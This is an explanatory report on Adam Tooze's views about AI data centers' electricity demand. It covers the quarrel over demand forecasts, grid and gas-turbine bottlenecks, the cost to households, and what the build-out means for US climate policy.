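# Adam Tooze on data-center electricity demand, the grid and climate policy

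## Tooze's energy writing and the size of data-center demand

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence (AI). They draw power day and night. Their total electricity use barely changed for most of the 2010s, so few people outside the industry gave it much thought. It has since grown considerably, and AI's demand for electricity has become a problem for utilities and climate policy. Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, writes about it as part of the larger subject of energy politics.

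Tooze is a historian, not an energy modeler, and made his name with books on the Nazi economy, the aftermath of the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. According to its publisher, his climate book, *Carbon*, treats climate politics as a struggle over trade, development and state power. In an interview with Natasha Lennard (2026) for the magazine *Public Seminar*, he described the book as the fifth in a series about the rise and fall of the modern West. When she asked him about climate justice, he began, "My reaction is that of a historian." His remarks on electricity are best read as a historian's too. He takes his quantities from agencies, banks and the financial press, and adds an account of who gains political power when those quantities change.

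### Where he writes, and what counts as his

Tooze's main outlet is *Chartbook*, an email newsletter with two forms that are easy to confuse when reading quickly. In the numbered essays, Tooze makes his own arguments. Top Links is a digest of charts, pictures and passages from other writers, advertised on the newsletter's front page as "Great links, images, and reading". The digest comes out much more often. Over about ten days in early September 2026, Tooze sent out ten issues of it and two numbered essays.

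A passage in Top Links is therefore a statement by its source, not by Tooze. One links issue, Tooze's *AI in the bond market*, includes figures on food insecurity from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, and an item from the website Carbon Brief on how the United Kingdom gave up coal, each with its own source line. He evidently thought both worth reading, but he might not defend every number in them, and the same is true of other people's articles about data centers that he passes on. His own views are easier to identify in his other outlets: the podcast *Ones and Tooze*, which he makes with the journalist Cameron Abadi, his columns for the *Financial Times*, and his regular interviews.

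Tooze's interest in AI's power supply developed alongside his writing on American climate politics. In August 2024 he published an essay on what the presidential election meant for the climate, and in October he complained in *Yelling at the TV* (2024) that the candidates were barely discussing the subject while hurricanes were striking the coast. A Top Links issue in June 2025 covered the shortage of gas turbines, which gas-fired power plants use to generate electricity. By September 2025 he was writing about AI's electricity in his own words, in *Malign coincidence*, an essay on the alliance between big technology companies and Donald Trump. He mentions there that he and Abadi had just begun a podcast series on AI, though it focused on the technology's cultural and social consequences.

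He has not paid consistent attention to the subject since. In spring 2026 he talked to Lennard at length about oil, solar panels and batteries but never brought up data centers. His July 2026 essay, *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI*, discusses the money behind AI but not its electricity use.

### How much electricity

Discussions of this subject use two units that people often confuse. Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total it uses over a period. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, since a year has 8,760 hours.

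The largest AI data center now operating is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. If the equipment drew that much all year, it would use about 8.3 TWh, or 1.7 percent of the roughly 485 TWh that the world's data centers used in 2025. This is a rough figure because it leaves out cooling, which would raise it, and assumes that the machines never idle, which overstates their use.

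The conversion overstates the output of power plants that do not run all the time. A gigawatt of solar panels yields far less than 8.76 TWh in a year because the panels generate nothing at night. Tooze likes to count solar in gigawatts, but he concedes to Lennard that it is "not the same as steady power" and needs batteries.

The 485 TWh figure is from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The IEA is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose numbers almost everyone in this debate uses. In November 2026 it projected that the total would reach about 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).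 The projected total implies growth of 15 to 16 percent a year, with the average draw rising from about 55 GW to about 114 GW.

Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity, about 1.5 percent in 2024, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. Larger percentages usually cover more than data centers. Buffard and Rochegonde (2025), writing for the French institute Ifri, put the whole information and communication sector at 9 percent of world consumption and AI alone at less than 0.2 percent, both of which can be consistent with the IEA's figure.

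Data centers in the United States used 183 TWh in 2024, about as much electricity as all of Malaysia, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. That is well over a third of what data centers used worldwide in 2025, when the global total was higher. Koomey, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* that data centers' share of American electricity rose from about 2 percent in 2020 to 4.4 percent in 2023.

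Growth in demand matters more here than its level, because utilities have to build for the increase. The Progressive Review's *Data centers using a lot of electricity* (2026) reproduces an Axios summary of the IEA's February 2026 forecast, in which American electricity demand rises by 2 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, twice the pace of the previous decade. Data centers account for about half of that rise, and without them growth would be close to its old rate. Globally, the IEA expects demand to grow by 3.6 percent a year, with factories, air conditioning and electric cars all contributing, and on its figures data centers account for roughly a tenth of the increase.

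Such averages also hide local strain. Data centers cluster, often on grids with little spare capacity, as Jason Bordoff noted when he interviewed Laura Cozzi, the IEA's chief energy modeler, for his Columbia podcast. Ireland is the extreme case. Its data centers use over a fifth of the country's electricity, more than households do, according to *Stopping the great AI energy squeeze will need more than data centres*, a *Financial Times* column not by Tooze. The sites are also getting bigger. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, added nearly 150 projects to its tracker in a year, and almost a quarter of them exceed 500 megawatts, as quoted in MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* A 500-megawatt site running at full capacity would use 4.4 TWh a year. That is a small addition to a country's demand but a large one to a county's, which is why *Electricity Demand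 Growth and Data Centers*, by Koomey Analytics and the Bipartisan Policy Center, treats national and regional growth as separate trends.

### The quarrel over forecasts

Nobody in the debate seriously denies that demand is rising. The dispute is about how far to trust projections of the next five or ten years, and the sceptics start with an earlier forecast that proved wrong. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that it was reasonable to expect that within a decade "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy". The energy analyst Michael Liebreich quotes the line in *Generative AI* under the heading "We've been here before". Amory Lovins, a physicist who has argued for energy efficiency since the 1970s, and Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for decades, both cite it as a warning.

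Huber and Mills's forecast was badly wrong. Two decades later, American data centers used about 2 percent of the country's electricity. The forecast covered more than data centers, but Koomey and colleagues estimate that all computing accounted for only about 6 percent of the world's electricity consumption in 2024.

The forecast came out too high because it extrapolated the growth in computing and neglected the gains in efficiency. Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the energy each unit of computing takes, so if computing grows tenfold while the energy per unit falls to a tenth, consumption stays the same. Buffard and Rochegonde describe world data-center use as stable at around 200 TWh a year until 2019, because efficiency gains offset enormous growth in computation and storage. Koomey and colleagues hold that forecasters are uncertain about both factors today.

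The sceptics also question the raw data. Utilities estimate future demand partly from their interconnection queues, the waiting lists of customers and power plants that want a grid connection. A company planning one data center can apply in several places and build wherever it gets the best terms. Each utility then counts a large new customer, and anyone who adds up the queues counts the same building three or four times. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, writes that far more data centers are planned than under construction. He draws on an interview with Clara Summer, a public advocate at PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people between Delaware and Illinois.

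Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026), a post on an academic group blog, goes further. It points out that the excitement has produced no comparable boom in power plant construction, and that developers have canceled or delayed some projects. This is weaker evidence of imaginary demand than it seems, because one would also expect few new plants if the demand were real but plants took much longer to build than data centers. Knowledge Problem describes such a gap in timing.

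Forecasters can fairly reply that the efficiency gains of the 2010s slowed. Buffard and Rochegonde report that power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total consumption to that of the computers inside it, has stopped improving. The ratio cannot fall below one, because a building cannot use less electricity than its own computers do, and an operator who has already cut the waste on cooling cannot cut it again. Chips and algorithms kept improving, yet consumption climbed from 200 TWh to 460 TWh by 2022, although part of that increase comes from including cryptocurrency in the later figure. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* also treats the years of level demand as over, but criticizes companies for disclosing too little for anyone to measure the increase well.

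The lesson of 1999, which sceptics sometimes stretch too far, is that electricity demand should not be extrapolated from computing alone. It does not show that efficiency gains will again offset the growth in computing, and since 2020 they plainly have not. Mills now directs the National Center for Energy Analytics, whose report *The Rise of AI* forecasts enough new American demand by 2030 to require 10 to 20 percent more natural gas production.

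Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions, which is a reason for everyone to be modest. The *Financial Times* column, written shortly after Microsoft's 2024 deal with the power company Constellation, repeated an IEA forecast that data centers' consumption would at least double by 2026. Consumption is far short of that, at 485 TWh in 2025, and the agency now expects the doubling around 2030. BloombergNEF's error was to forecast too little demand. In December 2025 it put American data-center demand in 2035 at 106 GW, 36 percent above its forecast from seven months earlier, which was therefore about 78 GW.

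Estimates of data-center electricity use in 2030 vary widely. Erald Kolasi's *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* cites about 1,500 TWh from the International Monetary Fund and more than 2,000 TWh from the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's estimate exceeds the IEA's by more than twice what all data centers used in 2025. The IEA's seems the safest of the three to plan around, because it requires only continued rapid growth, while McKinsey's requires consumption to quadruple in five years. Lovins would add that the IEA also expects renewables to add ten to twenty times as much to the world's electricity supply as data centers add to demand. That is true, but it is of limited help to a utility with one very large customer and no spare capacity.

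Tooze has kept out of this quarrel. Neither *Malign coincidence* nor *Alien v. Predator* gives a figure for data-center electricity, and he doesn't endorse or attack a forecast in either. In September 2025 he asked a more basic question, "What if the hyperscaling is hype?" Hyperscaling is the giant build-out of AI computing by a few firms, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. He meant financial hype. He had just remarked on how casually Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars, and he next wondered about another shock like DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap model had rattled investors that January.

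Still, the question matters for electricity demand because the projections for 2030 assume that the spending continues. If investors lost faith, many of the planned sites would never use any electricity, and the sceptics would be right for reasons largely unrelated to efficiency or duplicate applications. Tooze did not estimate how likely this was. He sketched a grid of four futures, according to whether Trump's movement and the AI boom each succeed or fail, and left the boxes unlabelled. By July 2026 he was no more definite about whether AI would transform the world: "It may. It may not. We don't know." He was struck that its builders were pressing ahead anyway.

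## Will power shortages stop the AI build-out?

Tooze thinks power shortages will not stop the AI build-out. He gives this answer in only a few sentences of his September 2025 essay *Malign coincidence* (Chartbook 410), and it depends on the essay's larger argument about time.

Silicon Valley had a liberal reputation, yet the heads of its biggest firms now flatter Trump in public. Greed and ideology seem to Tooze too weak to explain this, so he looks to the investment boom. The hyperscalers believe that the present race for computing power will decide the future and that none of them can risk slowing down. Most of all, they want Washington to keep regulators, antitrust lawyers and courts out of their way. Trump's movement is in a hurry too, since it has one presidential term to remake American institutions and prepare a successor. The two sides may share little else, but they agree that "the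 long-term future will be defined between now and 2028". Tooze calls this a coincidence because neither side needs the other in any deep sense, although the firms get tax cuts and little interference while Trump gets a boom.

Such an alliance could still break down over practical matters, and Tooze suggests electric power may be the most important. He thinks Trump's turn against renewables "makes no sense from a business or tech point of view", since it restricts the supply of power, which the firms badly want. But he expects it mainly to "raise costs at the margin", and he warns against betting that a lack of windmills will hold the hyperscalers back. He adds that the Gulf has plenty of energy.

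Tooze gives no figure for the extra cost and doesn't mention delay. In *Alien v. Predator* (Chartbook 456), he returns to the alliance and to Washington's failure to steer AI. He writes that the Manhattan Project's engineers worked under state control, whereas private money drives AI and the Pentagon intervenes only occasionally, when a new model alarms it. He doesn't discuss electricity there, so his 2025 claim has to be tested with other people's numbers, and price and delay need separate tests.

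### What expensive power costs a builder

Suppose a data center draws a constant gigawatt, which is 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. Paying $40 more per megawatt-hour would add about $350 million to its annual electricity bill. Figures in Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), an essay in a journal of political economy, imply that data centers usually pay between $50 and $100 per megawatt-hour, so the bill would rise steeply, by 40 to 80 percent.

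The extra $350 million a year is small beside the cost of the site. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW and cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). That is at least $33 billion per gigawatt, and the extra power cost is about 1 percent of that each year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, similarly reasons that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Tooze is therefore right about price, and would be even if the premium were twice as large.

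Delay costs far more. If the owner writes off the $33 billion over five years, a finished campus standing idle for a year wastes about $6.7 billion, or nineteen times the annual premium. Paying the premium for five years would cost roughly as much as three months of delay. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because buildings outlast chips and a builder who expects a delay can order the chips later. Still, the cost of delay helps explain why the hyperscalers will pay so much for electricity they can get soon.

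### Waiting for the grid

Before a grid operator connects a power plant or a large customer, its engineers model the grid at peak demand, look for equipment that the new connection would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading it. The applicant then decides whether to proceed. According to Works in Progress, applicants eventually withdrew 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force engineers to redo later applicants' studies, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

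Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to the main Texas grid had requested a total of 143.5 GW, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. Many of these requests are duplicates or speculative, but they still slow down the serious ones.

The most worrying 2026 figures come from *Thinking fast, building slow*, a study by the German insurer Allianz. It finds that a company can build a data center in under two years but may wait up to seven for a grid connection in a congested area such as Northern Virginia. Equipment is also scarce. A large site needs transformers to lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level its wiring can take, and manufacturers now need several years to deliver critical grid equipment. Half of the 12 GW of American data-center capacity that developers had planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation.

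That last figure is the best evidence against Tooze, but it counts delayed and canceled projects together. A campus delayed from 2026 to 2027 would still open within his 2028 horizon.

A developer can try to avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but gas turbines also have a long waiting list. In June 2025, Tooze's Top Links ran an item on "the turbine crisis" from Heatmap, an energy news site, which reported that GE Vernova and its rivals had orders stretching to 2029 and beyond but were reluctant to spend on expansion. Heatmap warned that the country could be left short of both gas power and renewables. The manufacturers' caution matters because there are so few of them. Argus Media reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have taken about 90 percent of orders for heavy-duty turbines since 2015.

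Turbine makers have since become more willing to expand. *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (Energy Central, 2025) reports that the company is raising its output to 24 GW a year by 2028. Siemens Energy's chief executive, quoted by Oil & Gas 360 (2026), said that his company sold 194 gas turbines in fiscal 2025, up from 100 a year earlier. Orders grew even faster. The trade site Renewable Energy Industry puts GE Vernova's backlog at 46 GW at the end of 2024 and about 83 GW a year later, with more than 100 GW expected in 2026. Even at the 2028 rate of output, 83 GW would take about three and a half years to build. The same site reports that gas-fired capacity under construction in the United States more than doubled in a year, to over 29 GW, which undercuts Crooked Timber's claim that AI has not set off a boom in power plants.

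According to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. The increase adds a one-time cost of about $400 million to a one-gigawatt plant. GridLab (2026) points out that other parts of a gas plant are also getting more expensive, but a hyperscaler can afford all these increases. The lead time is a bigger obstacle. Wood Mackenzie puts it at six years, so a buyer who ordered in late 2026 would receive the turbine in about 2032. In Tooze's account, both sides expect the future to be settled four years before that.

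His remark about windmills therefore seems hasty. Solar panels, wind farms and batteries don't need gas turbines, and developers can usually build them sooner than a large gas plant. By obstructing these projects, the administration delays the hyperscalers as well as raising their costs.

The grid also has more room than the queues suggest, because operators size it for a few hours of peak demand. A Duke University study, summarized by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that about 100 GW of new demand could connect in the near term without new plants or lines if the new users cut back when the grid is under strain. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 GW if data centers gave up 0.25 percent of their annual consumption, equal to about 22 hours at full power. Either amount would cover the 50 GW that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in 2025 that American AI would need by 2028.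 But the owner of a $33 billion campus is reluctant to run it below full power, and Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be cutting back if it were easy. In early 2026 the Department of Energy used emergency powers to force some data centers onto backup generators at peak times, according to Allianz.

### Gas on site and nuclear on paper

Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest to avoid waiting for grid power. When its first Memphis data center opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and ran the site partly off the grid for months. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Builders who cannot get a heavy-duty turbine can combine smaller machines. *Waiting on watts*, a podcast from CoBank, which lends to rural utilities, discusses turbines adapted from jet engines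 as one such workaround. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering off-grid power but describes it as a temporary measure, since the grid is more reliable and on average cheaper.

The hyperscalers have also signed contracts for nuclear power. The companies announced these capacities and dates:

| Buyer and supplier | Capacity | Promised date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
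| Microsoft, Constellation (Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) | 835 MW | 2027, originally 2028 | Closed in 2019; restart in preparation |
| Google, Kairos Power | Up to 500 MW | First reactor 2030, the rest by 2035 | New design, not yet in commercial use |
| Amazon, Talen (Susquehanna) | 1,920 MW | Full amount by 2032 | Existing plant, already running |
| Amazon, X-energy (Washington State) | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW | Early 2030s | New design, not yet in commercial use |
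| Meta, Constellation (Clinton) | 1,121 MW | June 2027 | Existing plant, already running |
| Meta with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo | Up to 6.6 GW | By 2035 | Existing plants and planned reactors |

Very little of this is new electricity that will arrive by 2028. A contract with a running plant may save it from closure, but the plant's output was already on the grid. Crane would add 835 megawatts, less than the Abilene campus alone will draw, and the new reactors are due in 2030 at the earliest.

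The contracts also give some reason to doubt Tooze's claim that the hyperscalers "don't care about anything five years hence". Google has contracted for reactors due as late as 2035, and Microsoft's agreement with Constellation runs for twenty years. He could reply that these contracts cost little for companies that spend tens of billions on chips. But a firm convinced that everything would be settled by 2028 would have little reason to sign them.

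Power shortages have delayed the build-out but not stopped it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Tooze was right about the outcome so far, but the obstacle he described as a cost is mostly a delay.

### How the cost reaches households

"At the margin" also has a technical meaning in electricity markets, which Tooze does not pursue. A grid operator uses the cheapest power plants first, then adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs, the marginal one, sets the price that all of them receive. If a new data center forces the operator to use a more expensive plant, every buyer in that market pays more, including the utilities that serve households, for whom even an increase too small to trouble Microsoft can matter.

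Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future. On the PJM grid, the auction's cost jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. The market's independent monitor blames current and forecast data-center demand for more than $23 billion of costs in recent auctions, according to Heatmap's *The Mystery of the Ratepayer Protection Act*. Works in Progress stresses the lack of new supply, and calculates that the auction would have cost 63 percent less if PJM had connected 30 percent of the renewable projects that had been waiting for five years or more. Both explanations can be true, since prices rise when demand grows and new supply cannot connect.

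Households also pay directly for wires and power plants. A regulated utility adds what it builds to its rate base, the assets on which regulators let it earn a profit, and recovers the cost from its customers. Heatmap reports that a utility in Louisiana plans to buy a $1.8 billion gas plant because of Meta's data center there, and that the purchase could add $8 a month to a typical bill.

New demand can also lower bills, because much of a grid's cost is fixed and higher sales spread it over more units. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which states with faster demand growth tended to have lower retail prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of the power, prices often rose less from 2020 to 2025 than nationally. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and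 What to Do About Them* (2026) that if data centers inherently raised household bills, similar growth in demand would raise them by similar amounts everywhere. That argument is too strong, because the same new demand affects a grid much more if it has no spare capacity.

Statewide averages can hide such differences. Allianz estimates that data centers already cost American households $1.4 billion a year, raising electricity prices by only 0.6 percent on average. But more than 40 percent of that cost falls on the 4.4 million household customers of five utilities in Northern Virginia, the Pacific Northwest and Arizona, which comes to at least $127 a year per household. At the most exposed utilities, prices rose by 24.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, and Allianz attributes 7.8 percentage points of that to data centers.

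### Making data centers pay

The debate centers on two remedies. One is a large-load tariff, a separate, higher rate that a state makes very large users pay. The other is to make the companies pay for the new generation and grid equipment that their sites need. In March 2026 seven technology firms made a White House pledge to cover the extra grid costs of their data centers. But Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told Heatmap that utilities and state regulators, who set the rates, were not involved.

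Congress then took up the idea in the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large users pay upfront for upgrades (Portuondo and Siegel, 2026, *Energy and Commerce lawmakers to introduce data center bill*). A House committee approved it unanimously, although the industry complained about late changes (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16 (CBS News, 2026, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*). Analysts quoted by Howland (2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*) thought the Senate was unlikely to act before the midterm elections and said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

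Peskoe called the bill "largely symbolic", referring to the version before the committee changed it. Congress cannot force state regulators to adopt a rate, and that version only asked them to consider a standard. Even a willing regulator would have trouble applying the standard. A substation may clearly serve a single data center, but a long transmission line serves many customers, and any formula for dividing its cost can be disputed.

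Phenomenal World's proposal would avoid that problem with a federal tax of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, with the money going into a public fund for the grid and for relief on household bills. A site drawing a constant gigawatt would pay about $131 million a year, far less than the $350 million premium that a hyperscaler could already absorb. The revenue estimate of nearly $100 billion over ten years is less reliable, because it implies that American data centers will use an average of about 670 TWh a year, more than three and a half times their 2024 consumption. At the 2024 level, the tax would raise less than $3 billion a year.

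## What data-center demand does to US climate policy

A gas plant emits the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever pays for it, so splitting the bill more fairly would not reduce emissions. Tooze wrote about American emissions in *Chartbook 303* in August 2024, a year before *Malign coincidence*, when data centers were still a side issue for him. He thought it was obvious that a second Trump presidency would be bad for the climate, and asked how much it would add to emissions and how much difference any president could make.

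### What he expected from a Trump victory

His most dramatic figure came from Carbon Brief, which had combined projections by several American research groups. It estimated that a Trump victory could add a cumulative 4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, compared with Biden's plans. That is about as much as the European Union and Japan together emit in a year. Under Trump, emissions in 2030 would be 28 percent below their 2005 level, but the United States had pledged a cut of 50 to 52 percent.

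Another forecast from that month was milder. Table.Media's *Carbon emissions* (2024) reports that the think tank Energy Innovation expected emissions of 4.92 billion tonnes in 2030 if Trump carried out the climate parts of Project 2025, a conservative blueprint for his presidency, and 4.14 billion under existing policy. The gap in that year is 0.78 billion tonnes, whereas Carbon Brief's 4 billion would imply more than a billion if it built up steadily. The forecasts probably differ largely because Carbon Brief compared Trump with Biden's plans, while Energy Innovation compared him with policies already in force.

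Tooze also used estimates from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expected less of Biden's policies and so found a smaller difference between the two candidates. It estimated that the US would invest about $6.5 trillion in energy between 2023 and 2050 under Trump and $7.5 trillion if the IRA survived. Reaching net zero, when a country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits, would take nearly $12 trillion. The IRA therefore closed less than a fifth of the investment gap between Trump's path and net zero. Tooze concluded that Biden's program was "only a small step towards sanity", and neither party had tried to restrain oil and gas production.

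Tooze still expected decarbonization to continue under Trump, but more slowly, mainly because solar, wind and batteries had become cheap relative to oil and gas. Solar was the cheapest way to meet new electricity demand with or without Trump. He also thought the IRA had enough support to largely survive, because four fifths of its benefits went to Republican congressional districts. Data centers come up only in a passage he quotes from *The Economist*, which says they add momentum to decarbonization because the tech giants needed ever more power and had publicly promised to cut their net emissions to zero.

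### "More, more, more"

That October, Tooze argued in *Chartbook 329 Yelling at the TV* that Trump and Kamala Harris disagreed about energy less than they pretended. Both thought America needed "more, more, more" of it. Harris had dropped her opposition to fracking and was championing the Biden administration's record oil and gas output, while Republican Texas was rapidly building solar farms and batteries. He saw in this a "muscular, nationalist, nuclear-curious, new energy coalition", which he named "Big Tent IRA".

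The AI companies in this coalition needed a great deal of steady power for their data centers, and they could hardly stay carbon neutral without a large expansion of carbon-free supply. Nuclear power could meet both needs, so big tech and the nuclear industry became natural allies. Tooze did not regard this as a climate policy, because a coalition that wants more energy of every kind has no reason to close oil wells.

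Tooze was also impatient with the subject of data centers, which he said had "attracted an inordinate amount of comment out of proportion to its actual scale". He expected factories, homes and vehicles to need even more electricity as they gave up fossil fuels, and he thought the key issue was transmission. The IEA's figures support him globally, since data centers account for only about a tenth of expected growth in electricity demand. In the United States, however, they account for about half of expected growth to 2030, so the attention does not look excessive there.

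Trump's policies are probably part of the reason. Wood Mackenzie had expected the country to have half as many electric vehicles in 2050 under Trump as in its main forecast. If fewer people buy electric cars, data centers make up a larger share of the remaining growth in electricity demand.

### The IRA after 2025

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which eliminated many of the incentives at the center of Biden's climate policy, according to the podcast *AI Power Demand and U.S. Energy Policy*. Wind and solar developers kept their tax credits only if they began construction by July 4, 2026, or finished by the end of 2027. Buyers of electric cars lost theirs in September 2025. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects remained eligible into the 2030s. By the time the act passed, the Trump administration had replaced Biden's aim of an energy transition with "energy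 dominance", as the Aspen Institute (2026) put it.

Tooze was right that Congress would not repeal the whole law, but he overestimated how well Republican districts would defend it, at least on wind and solar. The law's support survived mostly for power sources that can run at any hour, which he had said the tech companies wanted. His "nuclear-curious" coalition was a better guide to the result than his count of congressional districts.

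The forecasts Tooze used run to 2030 and 2050, so the years since can test them only in part. American emissions rose by a little over 2 percent in 2025 after two years of decline, as coal plants ran more and a cold winter increased heating. One year of growth is too little to establish a reversal, and most of the new tax rules had barely taken effect. Solar panels and batteries made up most of the capacity that developers added in 2025 and planned for 2026. This fits Tooze's argument about prices, but developers were also hurrying to meet the deadline for tax credits. Construction after 2027 will better show whether solar power can compete on price alone.

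Tooze seems to have become less confident that prices will drive the shift to green technology. In 2024 he described Trump as a brake on a trend that market forces were driving. In spring 2026 he told Lennard that the United States, as the largest producer of oil and gas and the largest consumer of fossil energy, could shut itself into a fossil-fuel economy. This would take a "singular and massive intervention" against green technology, but he treated it as a choice the country could make.

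### Adding without replacing

Tooze's doubts about the word "transition" go back further. In January 2025 he reviewed *More and More and More*, by the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, for the *London Review of Books*, and published a companion essay as Chartbook 347. In the usual history of energy, people moved from muscle, wind and water to coal, then to oil and gas, and will now move to renewables. Fressoz told CNRS News that this version makes the coming change look like a repeat of earlier ones, when it is unprecedented.

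On his account, people have mostly used new fuels alongside the old ones. They now burn about 2 billion cubic metres of felled wood a year, three times as much as a century ago, according to a passage quoted in Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026). Energy sources also depend on one another. Coal miners held up their tunnels with timber, and today oil-burning trucks carry charcoal into African cities. Using more of one fuel can therefore raise demand for another that it was supposed to replace.

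Tooze accepts the main point in Chartbook 347 and cites China's coal-powered growth since 1990 as the most dramatic proof. In the review he calls "the deliberate exit from and suppression of" today's main fuels a project without precedent. The blog post *Green energy will supplement conventional energy rather than replace it* (2025) introduces his review under a title that treats this history as a forecast. Tooze is more careful, writing that Fressoz "doesn't wish to dismiss the possibility of change". The lack of precedent is a reason to expect difficulty, but it hardly proves that such an exit is impossible.

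Fressoz's critics reasonably object to the level at which he counts. Nafeez Ahmed, in *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"*, argues that he masks rapid transitions all over the world. American coal is an example. In *Yelling at the TV*, Tooze himself says that coal fell from about half of the country's electricity in 2008 to 16 percent. So a fuel can be replaced, although much of what replaced American coal was gas. Jacobin adds that Fressoz's book has little theory. This matters for the future because we can't judge whether old fuels will persist again without knowing why they persisted before.

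The application to data centers is this report's inference from the history, not Tooze's claim. Suppose a company runs a one-gigawatt site on a mixture of gas and solar power. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so gas alone would produce about 3.5 million tonnes a year. If solar panels and batteries supply 40 percent of the electricity, emissions fall to 2.1 million tonnes. The company can truthfully say that its solar panels avoided 1.4 million tonnes, but the site still adds 2.1 million tonnes a year compared with not building it.

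Solar power reduces total emissions only when it makes some fossil-fuel plant run less. A company's solar farm can do this by supplying the grid at midday, so that gas plants elsewhere cut their output. But if the company's own demand grows faster than the clean power it buys, those plants will have to run again by evening, probably along with some new ones. Solar and gas then grow together, which is Fressoz's pattern on a small scale.

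### Pledges and certificates

Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030 and to offset the rest. Microsoft has pledged to be removing more carbon than it emits by the same year. But in 2023 Google's reported emissions were 48 percent above their 2019 level, and Microsoft's were 29 percent above their 2020 level. To meet its target, Google would have to cut its emissions by two thirds between 2023 and 2030. Electricity accounts for only part of these totals, which also include what suppliers emit in making steel, concrete and chips for new data centers.

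A company can also report lower emissions than it causes. The owner of a wind or solar farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A company that buys enough certificates may report that it runs on renewable power while its data centers draw on gas. If the wind or solar farm would have kept running anyway, the purchase lowers the company's reported emissions but not actual emissions. A group of Amazon employees calculated that 68 percent of their company's certificates had been sold separately from the electricity and had not paid for new renewable projects.

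Contracts for new plants do more good, but they leave a problem of timing. A company can buy as much solar electricity in a year as its data center uses and still depend on gas every night. Some tech companies took this problem seriously, and Heatmap credits them with pioneering new ways to measure and use zero-carbon power. They were also reliably among the country's largest buyers of renewable electricity. But Heatmap reports that they have put "speed to power" above everything else since the AI boom began.

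### Decades of gas?

The energy analyst Chris Nelder and Bill McKibben fear that this haste will commit the country to gas for decades, because a gas plant can run for thirty years or more. Once the plant is built, the construction money is already spent or owed, so a new solar farm has to compete with the cost of fuel and upkeep alone. Where a regulated utility owns the plant, its customers go on paying for it even if the data center closes. That would happen to customers of the Louisiana utility that is buying a gas plant because of Meta if the AI boom turned out to be the hype that Tooze wondered about and the data center closed.

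The United States has over 29 GW of gas plants under construction. If they run at 60 percent of capacity, they will emit around 60 million tonnes a year, or 1.8 billion tonnes over thirty years. That is nearly half of the 4 billion tonnes that Carbon Brief attributed to a Trump victory, although not all of these plants are for data centers and some will replace coal. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

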